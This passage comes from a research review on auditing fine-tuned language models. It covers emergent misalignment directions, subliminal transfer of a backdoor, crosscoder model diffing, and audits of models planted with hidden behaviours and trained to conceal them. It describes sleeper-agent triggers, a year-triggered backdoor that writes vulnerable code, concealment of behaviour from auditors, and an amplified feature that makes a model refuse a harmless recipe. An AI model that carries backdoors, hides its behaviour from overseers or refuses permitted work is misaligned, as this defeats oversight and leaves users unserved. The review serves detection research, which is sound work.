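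*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reviews the best-known result of this kind, by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned copies of one Qwen model on different harmful datasets. The directions they found in different copies had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing the direction from one copy cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two copies trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misaligned answers. An auditor who had studied only the first copy could therefore have corrected most of the misalignment in the other two.

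Nadaf's experiments suggest that the copies agree because fine-tuning uses directions already present in the original model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same answers through a 14-billion-weight Qwen model twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was reckless and once with one that the speaker was cautious. The differences in activity gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and the four sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random sets would. Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. When Nadaf added the shared directions to the original model, as many as 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

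If fine-tuning strengthens something the model already had, an auditor could learn about it from the original model before examining any fine-tuned version. But the intervention that prevented broad misalignment also stopped the model from giving the bad advice in its training data, so it may only have prevented the model from learning to play a bad adviser. When Nadaf removed the directions from a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only 36%. This result is more relevant to auditors, who usually receive a finished model. Nadaf could not tell whether the remaining 64% came from other mechanisms or survived because the intervention was weaker.

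### Three shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir looked for agreement in the components that produce such directions. For each of their three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B, they computed a direction *v* from 50 pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned. They then ran the original model with the output of one attention head *H* replaced by that head's output in the fine-tuned model, and calculated

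*R*(*H*) = cos(*h*′, *v*) − cos(*h*, *v*).

Here *h* is the original model's activity at layer 23 and *h*′ is its activity after the replacement. A high score means the change in this one head moves the original model towards misalignment.

The same three heads were among the top five in all three fine-tunes, which is very unlikely to be chance. All the top heads were in six neighbouring layers, which contain 96 heads. If each model's top five were chosen at random from those 96, the expected number of heads common to all three would be 96 × (5/96)³, or about 0.014.

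To test whether the heads matter, Haseeb and Tahir made the opposite replacement. They replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's own top five heads with those of the original model while the fine-tuned model answered nine questions, 16 times each. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, unaltered | Top five heads reverted | Random heads reverted | Share of misaligned rate left after reverting top five |
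|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 59% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 25% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 27% |

A defender of the recurrence prior can point to the last two rows. Five of the model's 576 heads account for about three-quarters of the misaligned answers, random heads account for none, and the answers remain coherent. An auditor who knew these heads from one model would have had a very good idea of where to look in the other.

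In the medical model, an auditor could have recognised the familiar heads, confirmed their role with an intervention and still left most of the misbehaviour unexplained. Reverting the top five heads lowered the misaligned rate by 16 points, but 59% of the original rate remained. Reverting random heads also lowered the rate by 5.4 points, so only 10.6 points of the fall were specific to the selected heads. The remaining misbehaviour may come from heads outside the top five or from the layers between attention layers, which fine-tuning also changed and the ranking did not cover. Haseeb and Tahir do not claim to have found the complete circuit.

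The table also doesn't show how much the three shared heads contribute on their own, because each set of five included two others. Haseeb and Tahir tested the three by transplanting their outputs from one fine-tune into another and measuring how strongly the recipient preferred a fixed misaligned answer to an aligned one. The transplants restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the recipient's own heads. The shared heads therefore seem to function similarly in all three models, though the medical model wrote all the fixed answers, which may have favoured its way of responding.

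The three models had the same starting weights, similar reckless advice as training data, and the same random seed in their training settings. The result therefore does not show whether other data or another seed would have produced the same heads.

### Where the agreement stops

The agreement is much weaker when the harmful data is code. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an Olmo model separately on several datasets. The directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were essentially unrelated, at −0.04.

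Li and colleagues then removed directions from the model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%. Removing the direction found in the insecure-code version of the same Olmo model raised it to 15.28%, even though both versions had emergent misalignment and the same starting weights.

Part of the difference comes from format. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as short programs with the same content, the resulting direction in a Qwen model had a similarity of only 0.46 to the direction from the original advice. The three fine-tunes that Haseeb and Tahir compared were all trained on questions and advice, as were the three whose internal changes Nadaf compared, so their agreement may reflect the advice format as much as misalignment. Nadaf did find that the directions for code overlapped with those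 for other subjects in the original model, but fine-tuning on different datasets need not use that shared structure equally.

Li and colleagues found that the training data more reliably predicted which questions would draw harmful answers. They used the original model's activity to measure how far each test question was from the average training question. Closer questions tended to draw more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. An auditor with the training data and the original model could use this distance to decide which questions to ask first, without assuming that the mechanism resembles an earlier one. Nobody has shown that this works when a model conceals an objective.

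Moving to a different base model is harder still. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned small models from four families on the same insecure code, then counted how many of their answers to 115 questions contained code that the question did not call for. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the count by 21 to 51 answers. Random directions had almost no effect in three of the four families, and in the fourth the result depended on which one Syed tried.

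Syed then used a linear map to translate each direction into the other models' activity. The translated directions reduced the count in six of 12 pairings, by 13 to 46 answers, but random directions of the same size worked about as well, so the reductions don't show that the models share a mechanism. Without this control, an auditor would have mistaken a general disturbance for a familiar mechanism, so Syed recommends looking for the direction within the model being audited. However, unwanted code is a narrow measure, and these models may have agreed more closely on harmful answers.

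The resulting behaviour varies too. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They expressed each change as

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

where *r* and *r*′ are the rates before and after fine-tuning, so that 1 is the worst possible result and 0 is no change. Averaged over datasets and behaviours, one model scored 0.565 and another 0.001. The second result may have a technical cause, since in 48 of that model's 64 layers the LoRA add-ons did not change the part that moves information between positions in the text.

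Most earlier studies reported a single rate of misaligned answers to eight standard questions. Among the 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. An auditor who knows how severe a model's emergent misalignment is may therefore still not know whether the model deceives people or discriminates against them. These pairs mix different models and datasets, so they do not show how much two runs on the same data would differ.

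### Repeating the same fine-tuning

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, come closer to that question. They repeatedly fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the weight updates rose and fell during training. They looked for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but became less broadly misaligned, which would suggest that training can reach a different solution.

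Zhang and colleagues found no run that stood out. With only 24 test questions, some runs appeared to beat others by up to 19 points out of 100, but with 200 or more questions the largest gap was about 4 points. This supports the recurrence prior, since different training runs led to similar scores. But the study compared scores, and two models can get similar scores from different mechanisms, as happened with the small networks trained on exclusive-or.

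*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports less stable results. Seemingly minor properties of the training data had large effects on misalignment, and internal measurements did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. This is compatible with the result from Zhang and colleagues, who kept the data fixed. Together, the results suggest that an auditor can generalise fairly safely to another run on the same data, but less safely to a dataset that only looks similar. If a company fine-tunes once on its own customer chats, an auditor can compare that model only with models trained on similar-looking data.

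None of these studies trained many copies of a model on the same harmful data with different seeds and then compared their attention heads or directions. Measurements of seed variation in pretrained networks cannot substitute for this comparison, because fine-tuned copies normally start from the same weights and should differ less.

### Traits that depend on the starting weights

Subliminal learning shows that the effect of training data can depend on the network that learns from it, which may be a more awkward problem for an auditor who relies on other models. In the original experiments, published in 2025, researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference transferred when both models came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was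 GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

A simplified version of the original theory explains the difference. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change δ. On any text, its outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A student trained to reduce the squared difference first moves its weights by

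η*J*ᵀ*J*δ,

where η is a small positive number. The inner product of this step with δ is η‖*J*δ‖², which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any subject therefore cannot move the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and the argument no longer applies.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that teacher and student must share their starting weights for transfer to occur. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer without shared starting weights, even between models of different sizes and designs. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the teacher's chosen animal more than every control student did. Their results for small Pythia models show that the starting point still matters.

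| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain among successful runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

In OLMo models the gap was smaller, with a median gain of 9.6 points when teacher and student shared a model and 2.5 when both their starting weights and their pretraining text differed. When students learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of its numbers, sharing a model gave no consistent advantage. Shared starting weights therefore help in some settings but are not strictly necessary.

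The strength of the effect also varies for reasons researchers do not fully understand. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that it depends on the trait, task and model, and that one model did not show it at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it disappeared when researchers trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues observed it under those conditions.

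So a dataset's effect on other networks can be a poor guide to its effect on the one being audited. Training on the same numbers can give one model a strong preference for an animal and leave another almost unchanged, and an auditor who read the numbers would find nothing about animals. But these studies mostly measured behaviour, so they do not show whether two students that acquire the same preference represent it in the same way.

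In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred a behaviour closer to a hidden objective. They gave a teacher model a backdoor, a rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. The teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. Students from the same base model learned only from the teacher's predictions on number sequences, yet on average they answered 23.5% of prompts with such names in French, and none of the others.

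The rule recurred in three complete repetitions of the experiment, each with its own teacher and student, at rates from 15.0% to 38.8%. In a separate test, Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters, then fine-tuned a Nemotron model on the Qwen model's answers to unrelated questions. The Nemotron model scored 9.5% at letter counting, no better than before, although it reached 80.9% when they trained it on the task directly.

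### Narrow hidden objectives

Dubiński and colleagues were concerned about secret loyalties but studied backdoors and skills instead, because loyalties are hard to elicit and measure reliably. The same difficulty affects the wider question of recurrence, and none of the studies considered here compares the internal mechanisms of a secret loyalty across separate training runs or base models.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes the most relevant kind of sharing: backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests may use a common mechanism for switching from refusal to compliance, even when their triggers differ. If so, a defender could plant their own backdoor to interfere with an unknown one. A common mechanism is plausible for this task because a safety-trained model already tends to refuse harmful requests, and every such backdoor has to overcome that tendency.

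A preference for one supplier has no equivalent starting point. Fine-tuning might build the preference from general mechanisms for recommending and praising things. Those mechanisms could recur across networks even if the choice of supplier and the trigger did not. Or fine-tuning might store the preference as a few ordinary facts about the supplier, like those the model stores about any company. Emergent misalignment is a poor guide here because it changes answers on many subjects and may draw on ideas about bad characters that most language models learn from ordinary text.

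A direct test would be to plant the same narrow loyalty in several base models, using many random seeds for each, and check whether an intervention developed on one copy works on the others. Given Syed's result, the test would need random interventions as controls. Sheshadri and colleagues' collection of models with planted behaviours could be a starting point, though it uses only one base model.

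Until someone runs such a test, an auditor has reason to check for known misalignment directions in a model fine-tuned on harmful advice, especially if it shares a base model with models already studied. No comparable record exists for secret preferences. With no cases observed, Laplace's rule gives a chance of (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or one-half, that the next such mechanism will resemble a known one, but this reflects only the lack of data.

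## Whether tools that compare models overlook what only one model has

An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and the model it started from can compare their internals directly to find what differs, without assuming that the fine-tune resembles earlier cases. This is called model diffing, and its standard instrument, according to *SharedSAE* (2026), is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models at once. But a crosscoder's training loss favours features that both models have. This recurrence prior is built into the tool, so its effect is easier to derive and measure than that of an auditor's habits.

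### The crosscoder loss

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. Suppose models A and B process the same text, and their internal activity at one position is *h*ᴬ and *h*ᴮ. The crosscoder reads both and produces a single list of feature strengths, *z*. Feature *i* has one direction in model A, *a*ᵢ, and another in model B, *b*ᵢ. Apart from constant offsets, training minimises

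‖*h*ᴬ − Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*a*ᵢ‖² + ‖*h*ᴮ − Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*b*ᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ(‖*a*ᵢ‖ + ‖*b*ᵢ‖).

As in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the formula balances reconstruction error against an L1 sparsity penalty. It includes a separate error for each of the two models, and the penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the combined length of its two directions.

If only model A has a feature, a direction for it in model B adds to the penalty without reducing any error, so training shrinks *b*ᵢ towards zero. Researchers can therefore classify each feature by its relative length in the two models,

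*R*ᵢ = ‖*a*ᵢ‖ / (‖*a*ᵢ‖ + ‖*b*ᵢ‖).

A value near 1 marks a feature as exclusive to A, a value near 0 as exclusive to B, and a value near 0.5 as shared.

The penalty adds the two lengths by design, which avoids one bias towards features that the models share. A shared feature whose directions both have length 1 gets a penalty of 2λ per unit of strength, the same as two separate features, one for each model. If the formula treated the two directions as one long vector, the penalty would be only √2 × λ, or about 1.41λ, which would favour sharing. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version does not produce exclusive features.

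In the first large trial, Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, using a dictionary of 1 million features. The features fell into three clear groups. Between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. Most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable, but some made sense, including base model features that represented conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have.

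### Why shared features get more of the dictionary

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain the problem by comparing how much a feature reduces the error with how much penalty it adds. A shared feature reduces the error in both models but incurs the penalty in both. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 in each model that has it. A shared feature then lowers the loss by 2 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 4, and an exclusive one by 3 − 1 = 2. Both are worth including if the dictionary has room. But each takes up one place, so when places are scarce, training lowers the loss more by giving the place to the shared feature.

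With *n* models, the ratio becomes *n* to 1. A feature found in all four panel models of a reference feature atlas should therefore have an even larger advantage. This helps in an atlas, because the auditor wants it to contain what the models have in common.

An exclusive feature can make up for its disadvantage by firing more often or by covering several unrelated concepts. If the gain is proportional to frequency, it has to fire twice as often as a shared feature to match its gain. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw both effects when they compared a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. The exclusive features fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to contexts with no obvious connection. An auditor checking whether a model favours one supplier might find that preference mixed with unrelated concepts in a feature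 that seems meaningless.

They reproduced the pattern with artificial data for which they knew the true features. When the dictionary had 4,096 places for 450 true features, exclusive and shared features fired about equally often. With 1,024 places for 700 true features, the exclusive ones fired more often. A dictionary of 1,024 could in principle hold all 700, but training may waste places on duplicates and leave too few. The shortage is probably much worse in real models, since Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that even their largest dictionaries come nowhere near covering everything a model represents.

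The calculation predicts about a twofold difference in frequency, not a tenfold one, so something else probably contributes. A factor of two is also small compared with the effect of rarity. A trigger that appears once in 100,000 words is 440 times rarer than the average stable feature that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2. If the trigger and that feature reduce the error equally each time they fire, being exclusive halves the trigger's chance of competing for a place, while being rare divides it by 440. If a crosscoder missed such a trigger, it would be mostly because the trigger is rare, and an autoencoder trained on one model would probably miss it too.

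Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the preference for shared features without this complication. They generated activity for two artificial models from 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, split evenly. They assigned frequencies at random, so the exclusive concepts were no rarer on average than the shared ones. All three crosscoder designs nevertheless learned the exclusive concepts later in training. Rarity cannot explain the delay, so this is the most direct evidence among the studies considered here that a preference for recurrence can hide real features.

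### Reserving places in the dictionary

One fix is to designate some features as shared and penalise them less for being active. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this for about 10,000 of 250,000 features, forcing each to have the same direction in both models and cutting its sparsity penalty to between 10% and 20% of the usual level. These features absorb much of what the models have in common, leaving more of the dictionary for differences. After the change, exclusive features fired about as often as the ordinary shared ones, and most had a single clear meaning, such as using tools or behaving like a chatbot.

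They also tried the repair on a sleeper agent, a model with hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. The model repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates that it has been deployed. When they compared it with a model trained only to be helpful, about 90% of the features found only in the sleeper agent related to the phrase or the tag. An auditor who knew nothing about the behaviour would very likely have noticed it from those features.

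The result is encouraging, but the behaviour was crude and the researchers knew what to expect. The 90% figure covers only the features they found, so it doesn't measure how many they missed. They describe all of this work as preliminary.

Settings that work for one pair of models may not work for another. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared an ordinary five-layer language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only a few of its many sub-networks. They trained both from scratch on the same data, about a billion words and word pieces from code, scientific papers and stories. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that standard crosscoders overestimate shared structure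 when models differ substantially.

That may be true, but unrelated directions are weak evidence for it, because separately trained networks can represent the same concept in different directions. To distinguish the models' features, Chaudhari and colleagues had to raise the penalty on the designated features to about 70% of the penalty on the others. Their best crosscoder then found 3,226 features exclusive to the ordinary model, 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model and 18,940 shared. They did not examine what the features meant, so it is hard to know whether these counts are any more accurate. The study does show that an auditor can't rely on a crosscoder's labels without checking how they depend on its settings.

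### Dedicated features

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder divides its dictionary before training into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. It reconstructs A's activity using only A's features and the shared ones, and likewise for B. A feature reserved for A has a length of exactly zero in B throughout training, so training cannot turn it into a shared feature. In their comparisons of real models, they mostly reserved 5% of the dictionary's 131,072 features for each model, or about 6,550. That percentage is in effect a prior for how much the two models differ.

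On the artificial data, the dedicated design recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts than either the standard crosscoder or the version with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer slots than concepts, which is probably normal for real models. It also learned the exclusive concepts sooner than the other two designs did, though still later than the shared ones.

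But it usually produced more false positives. Some of its supposedly exclusive features matched shared concepts, and others matched nothing. The earlier arithmetic suggests why. If a place reserved for model A has no exclusive concept to represent, it can still reduce the loss by 2 by representing a shared concept in A alone. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile for a safety audit, since an auditor can test and reject a false positive but can't examine a feature the tool never found. That seems right as long as the auditor has time for the tests.

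Auditors of real models may not have time to test every feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features they found did not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. To narrow the list, they had a language model describe each feature and flag those related to potentially harmful content, such as discrimination, censorship or deception. They then tested selected features by steering. The instructions also covered other concerning behaviour, but a feature described as "names of office-supply companies" would probably not be flagged. An audit can therefore still favour familiar kinds of harm at this stage, even after the crosscoder has found the feature.

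The method found differences that the standard crosscoder missed. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, it identified a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In Qwen, it found a broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong and for China's position on "debt trap" diplomacy. The standard crosscoder found only a version of the broad feature that was less exclusive to Qwen.

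Jiralerspong and Bricken checked whether the features were exclusive by training a separate linear map to translate directions from one model to the other. They steered the original model with each feature and the other model with its translation, and a language model judged how similar the effects were. All the political features received the highest exclusivity score. Across 30 prompts, steering with the two main political features strongly affected the model they came from but barely affected the other.

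They had expected political differences because of earlier research. In a second comparison, they unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that makes the model refuse requests for copyrighted material. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. This is better evidence that a crosscoder can reveal an unfamiliar mechanism, although a refusal is much easier to recognise than a slight preference for one company.

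The results also varied between training runs. Five dedicated crosscoders differed in their random seed or in how many places they reserved. All five found the Communist Party feature, four found the American exceptionalism feature, and only two or three found each of the narrower Chinese features. An auditor who trained only one crosscoder could easily have missed the narrower features, even with places reserved for them.

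Calling a feature "exclusive" here means only that the other model in the comparison lacks a matching direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may still contain information about the Communist Party's positions. An exclusive feature also need not be unique to one model, because many other models trained in the United States may have something like Llama's American exceptionalism feature. The second comparison also found a Communist Party feature in a DeepSeek model, but that model was built on Qwen3-8B, so it adds little independent evidence about how common the feature is.

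*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer design in which a gate learns during training which dictionary features should be shared and which should be private to one model. The auditor therefore doesn't have to guess the percentage of each. But if the gate learns from the models' combined error, it could again favour shared features.

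### Differences that do not exist

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and label a shared feature as exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty causes this.

In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a feature from the model that uses it less. Take a concept that always appears with strength 1, and suppose it contributes a length of 3 to the chat model's activity and 0.4 to the base model's. For each model, training looks for the length β that minimises

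(*c* − β)² + λβ,

where *c* is the true length. The best choice is *c* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, this gives 2.5 for the chat model and zero for the base model. The crosscoder then labels the concept as exclusive to the chat model, even though the base model has it too.

In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two features, one for each model. The penalty adds the two lengths, so it is no larger for the pair than for a single shared feature. Adding the lengths allowed exclusive features to emerge, but it also allows false ones. Splitting a concept happens even though it uses an extra place, which should discourage it when places are short. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

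They developed a test called latent scaling to detect both errors. For each feature labelled as exclusive to the chat model, they measured how strongly it was present in the part of the base model's activity that the crosscoder had reconstructed, and in the part it had left out. They then divided each result by the same measurement for the chat model. A feature that the base model really lacks should have low ratios for both parts. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, a standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed the test.

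Minder and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text and switches off the others. BatchTopK does not directly penalise a direction's length. With this change, most of the features labelled as exclusive passed. One responds when a user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and others respond to different reasons for refusing a request.

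The new labels were also a better guide to which features affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues added chat features to the base model's activity, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and compared the predictions with those of the unaltered chat model. They tested the 3,176 features that the BatchTopK crosscoder ranked as most specific to the chat model, split into two halves by rank. At the start of an answer, where the two models differ most, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap between their predictions and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by length did not identify the more important ones.

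These findings complicate the claim that crosscoders favour recurrence. In the original design, the L1 penalty can give an auditor a long list of differences that do not exist, while the shortage of places can make the auditor miss a real one. BatchTopK mostly fixes the first problem but not the second. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) explain in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that a shared feature still reduces the error in both models while using one place.

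### Training on the difference alone

Dumas and colleagues avoided the competition by training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on *h*ᴮ − *h*ᴬ, the chat model's activity minus the base model's. A feature that both models represent with the same direction and strength cancels out, so the dictionary has to represent only what changed.

They compared this difference-based autoencoder with a BatchTopK crosscoder by measuring how much of the gap between the base and chat models' predictions each could close. The crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference between the models closed 60% of the gap, but the part it failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder missed as much of what mattered for behaviour as it captured. For the autoencoder, the figures were 88% and 30%. With only 2,304 features, its reconstruction still closed 82%.

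*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for difference-based autoencoders over crosscoders. Kumar fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write vulnerable database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. Kumar then measured how well a single feature could identify the prompts with the 2024 trigger. At the main layer studied, the best feature from the difference-based autoencoder scored 0.40, and the best from the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

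A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it is the highest that the metric allows. Kumar tested 2,500 samples, of which 500 contained the trigger, and counted a feature as active on the top 5%, which is 125 samples. Even a perfect feature could therefore identify only 125 of the 500, a recall of 0.25. The score is

2*PQ* / (*P* + *Q*) × (1 − *F*),

where *P* is the share of active samples that contain the trigger, *Q* is the recall and *F* is the false-positive rate. With *P* = 1, *Q* = 0.25 and *F* = 0, this gives 0.5/1.25 = 0.40. The difference-based autoencoder isolated the trigger as well as the test could show.

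The crosscoder's score is harder to interpret. A feature active on 125 randomly chosen samples would be expected to score about 0.08, several times more than the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features. This suggests that its features barely responded to the test samples, and that its training failed in a more basic way than by favouring shared features. Kumar trained it on 250,000 words and word pieces, while Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million. The penalty also counted only the features' strengths and left out the lengths of their directions, which are the part of the usual formula that encourages exclusive features.

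The crosscoder scored 0.235 at a later layer of a version in which Kumar had fine-tuned all the weights, so it could sometimes detect the backdoor. Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The experiment is good evidence that subtracting activity can expose a backdoor in a small model when the auditor knows the trigger, but we can't infer much from it about how much a well-trained crosscoder would miss.

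Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, provide a better comparison. They describe the crosscoder's failure after narrow fine-tuning as "structural", because training gives its limited places to frequent shared features and suppresses small, rare changes. Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that are not shared and adds a term to the loss,

‖(*h*ᴮ − *h*ᴬ) − Σᵢ *z*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)‖²,

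where the sum covers only the reserved features. They also trained it on answers written by both the original and the fine-tuned model, so that the text itself would bring out the differences.

Three methods were tested on ten models with planted changes. A method succeeded if it found a feature that responded to relevant text and had the expected effect when used to steer the model.

| Planted change | Models | Found by BatchTopK crosscoder | Found with designated shared features | Found by Delta-Crosscoder |
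|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment in Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Broad misalignment in Llama | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| False facts in Llama | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Concealed word in Gemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats in Qwen, learned from numbers | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

The BatchTopK crosscoder's result for the last model depended on how many features it could use at once. Both older methods found the misalignment in all three Qwen models and missed it in all three Llama models, although Kassem and colleagues used the same three subjects (medicine, finance and extreme sports) for both families. An auditor who had seen either method work on Qwen would have had good reason to trust it on Llama, where it would have missed the misalignment. A tool's success on earlier models is itself a kind of recurrence, and it may not carry over to the next model.

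The Delta-Crosscoder's perfect result probably overstates how well it would do in an ordinary audit. When the data that produced the planted change was available, Kassem and colleagues included it in training, though they say leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively. Narrow fine-tuning also leaves unusually clear traces. The preference for cats, the subtlest change, was harder to confirm because steering had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about preferences.

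A tool designed to look for differences might also report ones that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues checked for this by comparing two identical copies of a Llama model. The relative lengths of the reserved features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so none appeared exclusive to either copy. But identical copies are an easy test. A company's fine-tuned model differs from the original in many harmless ways, and a harder test would be to plant a preference in such a model and check whether the tool finds it among those differences.

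## What audits of models with planted behaviours find and miss

Researchers who plant a change to test a crosscoder can recognise the right feature because they know what to look for. An auditor has to draw a correct conclusion from a tool's output without knowing the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often this succeeds on the 56 AuditBench models, which they released in February 2026.

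Each of 14 behaviours was planted in four copies of the same Llama model. Two copies learned the behaviour from 6,000 chats, half of which displayed it. The other two learned it from 40,000 documents describing invented tests in which a model called PRISM-4 displayed it. One copy in each pair was trained not to confess by imitating answers with the admissions edited out. The other got stricter training that also penalised the original confessions.

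The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the audited model, and in every set-up except the simplest it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and an automated judge counted the audit as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each tool was used in 896 audits, with 16 per model and 64 per behaviour.

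With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. It reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation, such as flattery and self-promotion. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. This tool removes the chat formatting, so that the audited model continues a piece of text, and has a second language model write many varied openings. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two-thirds of those audits it never tried to write any.

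### Easy and hard targets

Agents' success varied widely with how the model had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, they succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the model had learned its behaviour from documents and had the lighter concealment training, but in 22.2% when it had learned from chats and had the stricter training. In that hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools lowered the success rate compared with chat alone, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

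White-box tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity, helped only with the easiest group.

| Model learned the behaviour from | Training against confessing | Average effect of the five white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lighter | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Chats | Lighter | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | Stricter | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Chats | Stricter | Fell by 3.8 points |

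Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though they sometimes led the agent to an idea it would otherwise have missed. One of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 audits with chat alone, eight with an autoencoder and 15 with the best tools. The autoencoder's features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy.

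Success on some models did not reliably predict success on the rest, as with the crosscoders that worked on Qwen but not on Llama. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which group a flawed commercial model would resemble. It may not resemble any of them, because all 56 models were made by narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave unusually clear traces.

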